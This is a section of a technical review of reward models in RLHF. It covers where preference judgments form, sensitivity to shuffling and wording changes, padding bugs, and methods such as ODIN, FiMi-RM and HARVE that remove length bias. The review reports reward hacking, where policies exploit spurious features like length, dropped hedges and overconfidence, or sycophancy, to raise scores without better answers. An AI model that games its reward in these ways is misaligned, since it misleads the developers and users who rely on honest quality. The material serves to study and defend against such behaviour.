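The judgment may appear late partly because it was measured with w, which is trained on the last layer's states. An earlier layer could hold the same judgment in a direction that w doesn't measure. The frozen-backbone probes trained by Xie and colleagues support this possibility, because each had its own weights and they did about equally well from layer 16 to layer 23.

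Nadaf also compared two ways of finding the components responsible for the score. Attribution splits the final score into the amounts each layer adds along w, and it identified the last few layers. Patching replaces one component's output with its output on the other response and measures how far the score moves. On the Skywork model, patching identified the first layers for one helpfulness pair and attention in layers 9 to 14 for one correctness pair. Across components, the two measures had an average rank correlation of −0.26 on Skywork and −0.03 on ArmoRM.

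Nadaf's patching results don't locate the judgment in any particular layer, though earlier layers could plausibly compute most of it before late layers write the score along w. Patching the first layer at every position is close to swapping the text, so a large effect there is unsurprising. The effect was also implausibly large, at 30 points when helpfulness pairs differ by 6.4 on average, which suggests that the patch pushed the network into states it never normally reaches. Nadaf also patched only one pair for each quality.

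### Shuffled sentences and small changes in wording

Researchers tested whether automatic scorers were sensitive to word order before reward models became common. *Out of Order* (2020) tested models that judge whether two questions mean the same thing by shuffling the words of one question in each pair. More than 83% of the models' correct predictions stayed the same.

Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Essay Scoring Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive*, shuffled the sentences of school essays and scored them with three neural networks. Scores changed by 10% for SkipFlow, 2% for a memory network and 3% for a model based on BERT, an early transformer. About half of the changes were increases. Two expert raters who examined a sample of the altered essays agreed that the scores should fall.

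BERT's hidden states depend on word order, so its small reaction to reordering reflects what the scorer learned rather than a limit of its design. Each scorer trained on at most about 1,800 essays on one topic. Modern reward models train on far more comparisons, and the summarization model from Stiennon and colleagues was sensitive to reversals of two people's roles. But such a reversal changes who did what, and a model could detect that without detecting that an argument is badly organized.

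Newer shuffling experiments examine hidden states or the policy's reasoning. *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation* (2026) found that shuffling more sentences made a collection of texts easier to distinguish by a language model's hidden states, although the token counts didn't change. The hidden states therefore contain information about sentence order that a readout could use. *CRoS* (2026) makes order part of the reward. It reorders the steps of a policy's reasoning and computes the probability a frozen model assigns to the final answer after the original steps and after the reordered ones.

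The audits by Fein, Xu, Christian and their colleagues didn't test whether reordering the sentences or steps inside a response changes its reward. Random shuffling wouldn't be enough for a useful test, which would need to separate reorderings that break the reasoning from those that don't. In a solution to 17 × 24, swapping "17 × 20 = 340" with "17 × 4 = 68" does no harm, but putting the total, 408, before both steps leaves it unsupported. If a reward model scores logic, only the second change should affect the reward.

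Researchers have tested small wording changes more directly. *Reward Auditor* (2025) adds things like stray spaces or a meaningless username to prompts and varies the style of responses. *reWordBench* (2025) measured the accuracy of ten reward models before and after several such edits. Adding quotation marks or extra spaces around punctuation lowered accuracy by at most two points, and deleting words lowered it by at most four. Accuracy can understate instability, because it doesn't change if an edit flips 30 pairs from correct to wrong and 30 from wrong to correct.

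### Padding and truncation faults

A last-token reward model also depends on software to find the last token. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* describes what the RewardBench team found after a user reported that the same reward model scored 42.9%, 47.6% or 48.0% on the same data, depending only on batch size.

To process several responses together, software pads the shorter ones with filler tokens. Hugging Face's standard classifier then looks for the end token to decide where to read the score. Many models also use the end token as filler, so the code has to work out which one marks the real end. If a response is too long, the software may cut off its last tokens, including the end token. This happened with a released model based on Mistral 7B. In one batch of five sequences, two had no end token where the score should be read.

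If a software error drops the end token, a last-token reward model loses the only state its head was trained to read. It may instead score a state from the middle of a sentence or from filler, and the score still looks normal, so nothing alerts the user. A model that averages 500 hidden states would lose only 1/500 of its input, though the same error could also add filler to the average.

The team turned off truncation and moved the padding to the left. Before these changes, the model in the user's report had an accuracy of 43.1% when processing one response at a time and 47.7% when processing five. Afterward, its accuracy was between 46.5% and 47.9% at all five batch sizes tested.

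They also found faults unrelated to the readout's position. Because of a batching error, a DeBERTa model gave five identical copies of a text scores ranging from −1.98 to −2.74. In most modern models, rounding also makes results depend slightly on batch size. Even a strong, correctly implemented reward model's accuracy rose from 76.4% to 77.6% as the batch size increased from 1 to 20, and the team considers errors of 1 to 3% unavoidable when measuring accuracy. Most of the accuracy changes that *reWordBench* measured after adding quotation marks or spaces are about that size.

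## Experiments that alter the readout to remove length bias and other exploitable features

Audits rarely show which part of a reward model causes a bias, so several teams have tested the readout more directly by adding a second head, penalizing certain patterns of scores during training, or editing the head's weights afterward.

### A separate head for length

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, put two linear heads on one hidden state: a quality head with score q = w_Q·h and a length head with score ℓ = w_L·h. Training combines three losses:

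1. The Bradley–Terry loss applies to the sum q + ℓ, so the two heads together have to account for the human choices.
2. A length loss pushes the correlation between q and the number of tokens toward 0, and the correlation between ℓ and the number of tokens toward 1.
3. An orthogonality loss, |w_Q·w_L|, pushes the heads to read different directions of the hidden state.

The length head is meant to capture whatever part of the human choices that length can explain. After training, the team discards this head and trains the policy on q alone.

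A single linear head can compute the sum of ODIN's two heads, q + ℓ = (w_Q + w_L)·h, so the second head adds no capacity, although Chen and colleagues suggest that it does. The finished reward model is also an ordinary linear head, so ODIN changes what the default architecture learns without changing what it can express.

The team trained reward models from Vicuna-7B on 22,065 human comparisons from the OpenAssistant dataset. In the test set, people preferred the longer response 66% of the time.

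| Reward model | Accuracy, preferred response longer | Accuracy, preferred response shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| ODIN without orthogonality loss | 83.3% | 44.8% |
| ODIN | 82.4% | 45.4% |

ODIN's overall accuracy was 69.2%, compared with 70.1% for the ordinary model, and its correlation with length was only −0.03. But it got most pairs wrong when people preferred the shorter response. Based on these figures, it chose the longer response in about 73% of pairs, compared with 78% for the ordinary model and 66% for the human labelers.

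The policy results are stronger. The team trained many policies with PPO and with ReMax, a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm, then compared GPT-4's ratings of policies with similar response lengths. Above about 210 tokens, the best ODIN policies beat the best policies trained on the ordinary reward model, even when the ordinary model's reward had a cap and a length penalty. Eight college students also preferred the ODIN policies' responses at three matched lengths, by a wider margin for longer responses. A preference for longer text can't explain these results because the lengths were matched.

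### Why zero correlation isn't independence

Correlation measures only a straight-line trend. If responses of 100, 200 and 300 tokens score 0, 1 and 0, the correlation between length and score is zero, even though length determines the score. A policy trained on this reward would learn to write 200 tokens whatever the question.

Measuring the correlation between length and score across prompts can also hide a length bias. Suppose one prompt has responses of 100 and 200 tokens that score 1 and 2, and another has responses of 300 and 400 tokens that score 0.5 and 1.5. The correlation over all four responses is zero, but the longer response scores one point higher on both prompts. The Bradley–Terry loss allows this because each prompt's scores can have a different zero point. ODIN computes its correlations over batches that mix many prompts, which may be why it still favored longer responses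 within pairs.

One remedy is a length head whose target would be the response's length relative to what the prompt needs, since a request for a definition and a request for an essay call for different lengths. ODIN's length head takes as input a hidden state that depends on the prompt, but its training target is the raw token count.

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth and colleagues found the mixed-prompt problem in a published correction that fits a local trend of reward against length and subtracts it. On responses to AlpacaEval prompts, the correction lowered the average size of the correlation between reward and length across prompts from 0.316 to 0.037. Within individual prompts, however, all four of the newer reward models favored shorter responses after the correction, and in three of them the length effect was larger than before.

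### Fitting a curve to the length bias

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, addressed nonlinear trends. Their method, FiMi-RM, has three stages:

1. Train an ordinary reward model.
2. Train a small network to predict that model's score from the length of the response alone.
3. Continue training the reward model on the Bradley–Terry loss plus the size of the correlation between its score and the small network's prediction. The two networks take turns training, so the prediction keeps up with the score.

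If the small network exactly predicts the average score at every length, the covariance between score and prediction equals the variance of the prediction. The covariance can then be zero only if the average score is the same at every length, which rules out the 0, 1, 0 pattern. The mixed-prompt pattern is still possible because the small network doesn't take the prompt as input.

The fitted curve rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, rose more slowly from 100 to 200, and had no clear trend beyond 200. Subtracting a fixed amount per token would therefore penalize long responses too much, because the penalty would keep growing after the reward had stopped clearly rising with length.

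Zhao and colleagues compared FiMi-RM with an ordinary reward model and their own run of ODIN, all built on Qwen2.5-7B and trained on about 30,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpful and harmless data. They used the reward models to select the best of eight responses and to relabel comparisons for DPO. GPT-4 compared the resulting responses with the starting policy's, and the table gives length-controlled win rates.

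| Measure | Ordinary | ODIN | FiMi-RM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all pairs | 70.8% | 70.3% | 69.0% |
| Accuracy, preferred response longer | 80.1% | 78.7% | 71.2% |
| Accuracy, preferred response shorter | 58.7% | 60.0% | 67.4% |
| Best-of-8 win rate | 70.3% | 71.6% | 72.8% |
| Best-of-8 length in tokens | 170 | 123 | 146 |
| DPO win rate | 68.1% | 68.2% | 70.2% |
| DPO length in tokens | 180 | 175 | 140 |

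FiMi-RM had the lowest overall accuracy on held-out pairs, but the responses it selected and those from models trained on its labels were the best, so accuracy did not predict response quality well here. The gains were smaller with Qwen2.5-1.5B, where DPO on FiMi-RM's labels beat DPO on the ordinary reward model's labels by only 0.2 points.

FiMi-RM may also have overcorrected. The accuracies in the table imply that it chose the longer response in about 55% of pairs, while the labelers did so in 59%. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that people often have good reason to prefer a more detailed answer and sometimes ask for a longer one.

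Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, replaced correlation with mutual information, which is zero only when two quantities are independent. A small network learns to predict a bias label, such as which of two responses is longer, from their final hidden states. The reward model trains on the Bradley–Terry loss plus a penalty for making that label predictable. Because the label compares two responses to the same prompt, this method also addresses the mixed-prompt problem. It also works for labels that aren't numbers, and the team applied it to length, sycophancy and formatting.

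The score depends only on the hidden state, so it can't carry more information about length than the hidden state does. But the penalty reliably measures that information only if the small network predicts well. Removing length from the hidden state could also make the reward model worse, because it needs information about length to check an instruction such as "answer in 50 words".

### Hidden states that grow too large

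The length of the hidden vector can distort a score too. Leaving out the constant, a linear head computes

w·h = ‖w‖ · ‖h‖ · cos ψ,

where ‖w‖ and ‖h‖ are the lengths of the two vectors and ψ is the angle between them. If ‖w‖ = 1 and cos ψ = 0.2, a hidden state of length 10 scores 2 and one of length 30 scores 6, although both point in the same direction. Unfamiliar text that produces an unusually large hidden state can therefore get an extreme score.

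Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* that ‖w‖, the norm of the readout weights, stays near 1 during training. The Bradley–Terry loss always falls when the gap between the chosen and rejected scores widens. Since ‖w‖ barely changes, training widens this gap mostly by moving the hidden states apart. The distance between chosen and rejected states grew during training and varied more from pair to pair. They argue that this variation is the main cause of overoptimization.

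Hong and colleagues' regularizer adds λ times the square of the batch's average score to the loss. By this formula, every response in a batch gets the same push, although they say it pushes hardest on the most extreme scores. A batch with scores of 10 and −10 averages zero, so it gets no penalty, just like a batch with scores of 0.1 and −0.1. They measured less variation in hidden-state length after training with the regularizer, but the formula doesn't directly explain this.

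The researchers tested robustness using ArmoRM as the gold reward. On new prompts, the ordinary models' rank correlation with the gold scores fell from 0.705 to 0.587 when the responses came from language models absent from the training data. The regularized reward models agreed best with the gold reward on all four combinations of familiar and unfamiliar prompts and responses. The gold score of a 1.5-billion-parameter policy kept rising during training under the regularized reward model but leveled off halfway through under the ordinary one.

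They then trained reward models from Llama-3.1-8B on Skywork's preference data and compared them with Skywork's own model on RM-Bench.

| λ | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Skywork's model) | 88.4% | 74.0% | 47.8% | 70.1% |
| 0.0001 | 87.4% | 74.3% | 47.9% | 69.9% |
| 0.001 | 85.0% | 73.5% | 52.1% | 70.2% |
| 0.01 | 81.9% | 72.5% | 55.7% | 70.0% |

The team's reported gain of more than 5 points is on the Hard pairs, where accuracy rose by 7.9 points. Accuracy on the Easy pairs fell by 6.5 points, and overall accuracy didn't change. The regularized model was less biased toward elaborate style, as was the mean-pooled Qwen3-8B model from Miao and colleagues, but it was no better at identifying correct answers.

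That shift seems to have helped the policy. After reinforcement learning against the 8-billion-parameter reward models, the policy trained with the regularized model gave 40% shorter responses on AlpacaEval 2.0 and had a 7% higher win rate. So two reward models with the same average accuracy can produce very different policies.

### Removing directions from the reward head

Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, edited finished reward models without any training. They start with pairs in which one response is sound and the other has a planted flaw, such as an invented authority or a missing caveat. For each kind of flaw, they take the pairs that the reward model ranks wrongly and average the change in the final hidden state from the sound response to the flawed one. If P projects a vector onto the space spanned by these average changes, the new head is

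w_new = w − αPw,

where α sets the strength of the edit.

For example, let w = (2, 1), and let the sound response have hidden state (2, 1) and the flawed response (1, 4). The change from the sound response to the flawed one is d = (−1, 3). The part of w that lies along d is ((w·d)/(d·d))d = (1/10)(−1, 3) = (−0.1, 0.3).

| α | Head | Sound response | Flawed response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 1) | 5 | 6 |
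| 1 | (2.1, 0.7) | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| 1.25 | (2.125, 0.625) | 4.875 | 4.625 |

Removing all of the head's component along d only produces a tie, so α must exceed 1 to reverse the ranking. The same is true for the average of the wrongly ranked pairs in the general method. This would explain why the team chose values between 1.10 and 2.50. At those strengths, the head penalizes the direction instead of ignoring it.

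The team tested eight reward models on RewardHackBench, their set of 1,203 pairs with 13 kinds of flaw. About two thirds of the pairs concern law, policy and compliance. For these pairs, two attorneys wrote or revised the sound answers, and GPT-5-mini added the flaws while keeping the length nearly the same. For each model, the edit targeted the three or four kinds of professional flaw that the model handled worst. The table shows accuracy before and after the edit.

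| Reward model | Targeted flaws | Other flaws | RM-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3-0.6B | 53.2% → 85.5% | 73.1% → 77.5% | 56.9% → 62.0% |
| InternLM2, 1.8B | 58.9% → 78.9% | 74.2% → 75.4% | 59.6% → 59.5% |
| GRM, Llama-3.2-3B | 46.5% → 82.9% | 84.8% → 84.4% | 53.0% → 56.6% |
| Skywork-V2, Llama-3.2-3B | 75.1% → 92.4% | 85.5% → 86.5% | 69.4% → 70.9% |
| RM-Mistral, 7B | 67.9% → 90.3% | 72.3% → 76.5% | 44.4% → 65.1% |
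| FsfairX, Llama-3-8B | 57.5% → 87.0% | 75.7% → 76.6% | 50.5% → 54.4% |
| Skywork, Llama-3.1-8B | 65.9% → 84.4% | 91.2% → 89.6% | 54.7% → 61.2% |
| InternLM2, 20B | 73.2% → 88.4% | 82.8% → 80.9% | 62.7% → 63.8% |

In every model, the edit raised accuracy on the targeted flaws by 15 to 36 points, more than fine-tuning with the same kind of pairs did. The gains average about 24 points on targeted flaws and 5.3 on RM-Bench Hard, though the paper's text gives averages of 21.1 and 2.4. The text also reports improvement on the other flaws in all eight models, but the table shows small declines in three.

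The RM-Bench gains are weaker evidence than the gains on targeted flaws, because the team considered RM-Bench results when choosing α. They are also uneven. In the GRM, Hard accuracy rose from 31.8% to 64.3% in chat but fell from 36.2% to 28.9% in mathematics.

Since the backbone didn't change, its final hidden state must already have contained the information needed to rank many of these pairs correctly. However, Liu and colleagues didn't train a policy or select responses with the edited models, so the results don't show whether the edit makes a reward model harder to exploit.

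### What a linear edit leaves behind

Editing the reward head removes only the directions that someone has found. If the hidden state has one entry for length and another for the square of length, the head can still reward length through the second after the first is deleted. The linear length correction from Fein and colleagues had a related problem on data it was not fitted to. On RewardBench 2, it raised the AllenAI model's correlation between length and reward from 0.37 to 0.44.

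Length bias can also work through features other than token count. *CoLD* (2025), which studies reward models that score steps of mathematical solutions, gives redundant phrasing and wordy transitions as examples. It trains a separate network to estimate how much of the reward comes from such features. It also subtracts a fixed penalty per token, because the trained estimate can become unreliable on unusually long steps.

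To test whether the HARVE directions mostly captured style, Liu and colleagues compared them with the difference between the hidden states of long and short responses that were both sound. Removing this style direction alone lowered accuracy on targeted flaws by 0.8 points on average, while removing only the rest of each HARVE direction raised it by 5.3 and removing the full directions raised it by 16.7. Liu and colleagues conclude that the flaws arise from interacting directions, but the same pattern could occur because accuracy changes only when a ranking flips. If a flawed response's reward is 3 higher and each partial edit reduces that lead by 2, neither edit alone changes the ranking, but both together reverse it.

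Some features are harder to correct for because they should raise a response's reward on some prompts and lower it on others. For example, agreeing with the user should raise the reward only when the user is right. If the hidden state encodes agreement but not whether the user is right, no linear head can make this distinction, and fixing the problem requires retraining the backbone.

### When another bias takes over

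A correction can remove the bias it targets and still make the policy worse, because optimization then raises the score through a different feature. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. To demonstrate it, they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO against an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, subtracting λ points from the score per 100 tokens, and ran each setting four times.

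| Measure | No penalty | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on MMLU, which is multiple choice, didn't change. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy where they started, so the penalty caused the changes. One likely mechanism is that hedges make a response longer and reward models already give hedged responses lower scores, so dropping a hedge raises the penalized score for both reasons.

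The experiment doesn't show that the extra confidence caused the errors. Confidence rose by only 0.04 while accuracy fell by 15 points, and a strong length penalty could also lower accuracy by making answers too short.

The team also proved that a benchmark of fixed responses can't distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one in general. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The policy reaches the exact optimum of reward minus the KL penalty, so each response's probability is proportional to π₀(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β).
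- There is a fixed list of surface features, such as length and confidence, and none of them is redundant. Some are spurious, meaning that true quality doesn't depend on them once the other features are known.
- The correction reduces the reward's linear dependence on one spurious feature, as measured on the benchmark.
- The benchmark's responses stay the same when the starting policy π₀ changes.

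Under these conditions, there are four starting policies for which every benchmark result is identical, even if the benchmark includes the true quality of each response. With the first, the correction raises true quality and shifts no other spurious feature. With the second, it raises quality but also shifts another spurious feature. With the third, it shifts another spurious feature without raising quality. With the fourth, it lowers quality without shifting any other spurious feature.

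The effect of removing length from the reward can depend on the starting policy. For example, suppose the features of that policy's responses are normally distributed and the reward is a weighted sum of them. Optimization then moves each feature's average by its covariance with the reward, divided by β. With β = 1, removing a weight of 1 on length subtracts the covariance between confidence and length from average confidence. If longer responses tend to be less confident, with a covariance of −0.5, average confidence rises by 0.5, but if length and confidence are unrelated, it stays the same. A benchmark made of other models' responses can't be used to determine which case applies.

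The theorem proves that such cases exist but not that they are common. It also doesn't cover a benchmark built from the starting policy's own responses.

A second theorem supports the test that Lamparth and colleagues propose. The outcomes can be told apart by examining responses from two policies, one optimized against the original reward and one against the corrected reward. Evaluators need to know the true quality of the responses and which features are spurious. In practice, the team recommends the following:

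- Use the corrected reward model for best-of-N selection or a short reinforcement learning run, with at least two starting policies from different model families.
- Report changes in length, confidence and sycophancy along with correctness and the usual benchmark score.
- Report the scale of the scores before and after the correction. Doubling every score leaves all rankings unchanged but affects the policy in the same way as halving the KL penalty.

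Passing the test shows only that none of the measured features took over. Sycophancy is one of those features because it can be linked to length. Eight language models wrote 14,375 responses to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. The responses that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the others. A length penalty could therefore encourage sycophancy, although it had no significant effect on sycophancy in the GRPO runs.

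None of the 30 published correction methods the team reviewed had all the evidence this test requires. Five lowered true quality in at least one setting. ODIN and FiMi-RM improved policies, as judged by GPT-4 or human raters, but neither team reported whether the policies became more confident.

### Preference data or architecture

For reward models with a linear head, most of the evidence suggests that length bias comes from the preference data. People preferred the longer response in 66% of the test pairs from the OpenAssistant dataset and 58% of those from the helpful and harmless dataset. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) found a strong correlation between length and score in a standard reward model trained on the helpful and harmless data.

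Reward models often favor length more than the labelers do, and this can happen without a fault in the architecture. Suppose length is the only cue a model has learned, and people choose the longer response 66% of the time. The model that best fits the data gives the longer response in every pair a 66% chance of being chosen, so it scores the longer response higher in 100% of pairs. A policy trained on that score would learn to write longer responses on every prompt.

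The clearest argument that length bias comes from the data is that the bias can change greatly while the readout stays the same. The newer reward models that Fein and colleagues audited penalized verbose solutions, although they use the same kind of head as models that favor length. ODIN and FiMi-RM also end up with ordinary heads. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025), which attributes length bias to spurious correlations in the training data, reduced it by changing the reward model's training loss. In PPO runs with Llama 3 8B, this worked better than subtracting a length penalty from an ordinary reward.

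In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2025) changed only the training data. They rewrote responses to be longer or shorter with the same meaning, and wrote others of the same length with worse content. If changing the length reversed a reward model's choice in more than half of the rewritten versions of a pair, they added length-matched versions of that pair to the training data, labelled with the reversed choice. They report less length bias and more concise policies. However, the new labels come from the reward model's own choices at equal length, so they could reinforce its other mistakes.

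Architecture matters more for implicit rewards, because they sum over tokens, and for mean pooling when the average includes the prompt.

A cleaner test would train several readouts on the same comparisons, balanced so that the preferred response is longer exactly half the time for every type of prompt. If optimizing a policy against one readout still lengthened its responses more than optimizing against the others, without improving them, the readout would be the likely cause.
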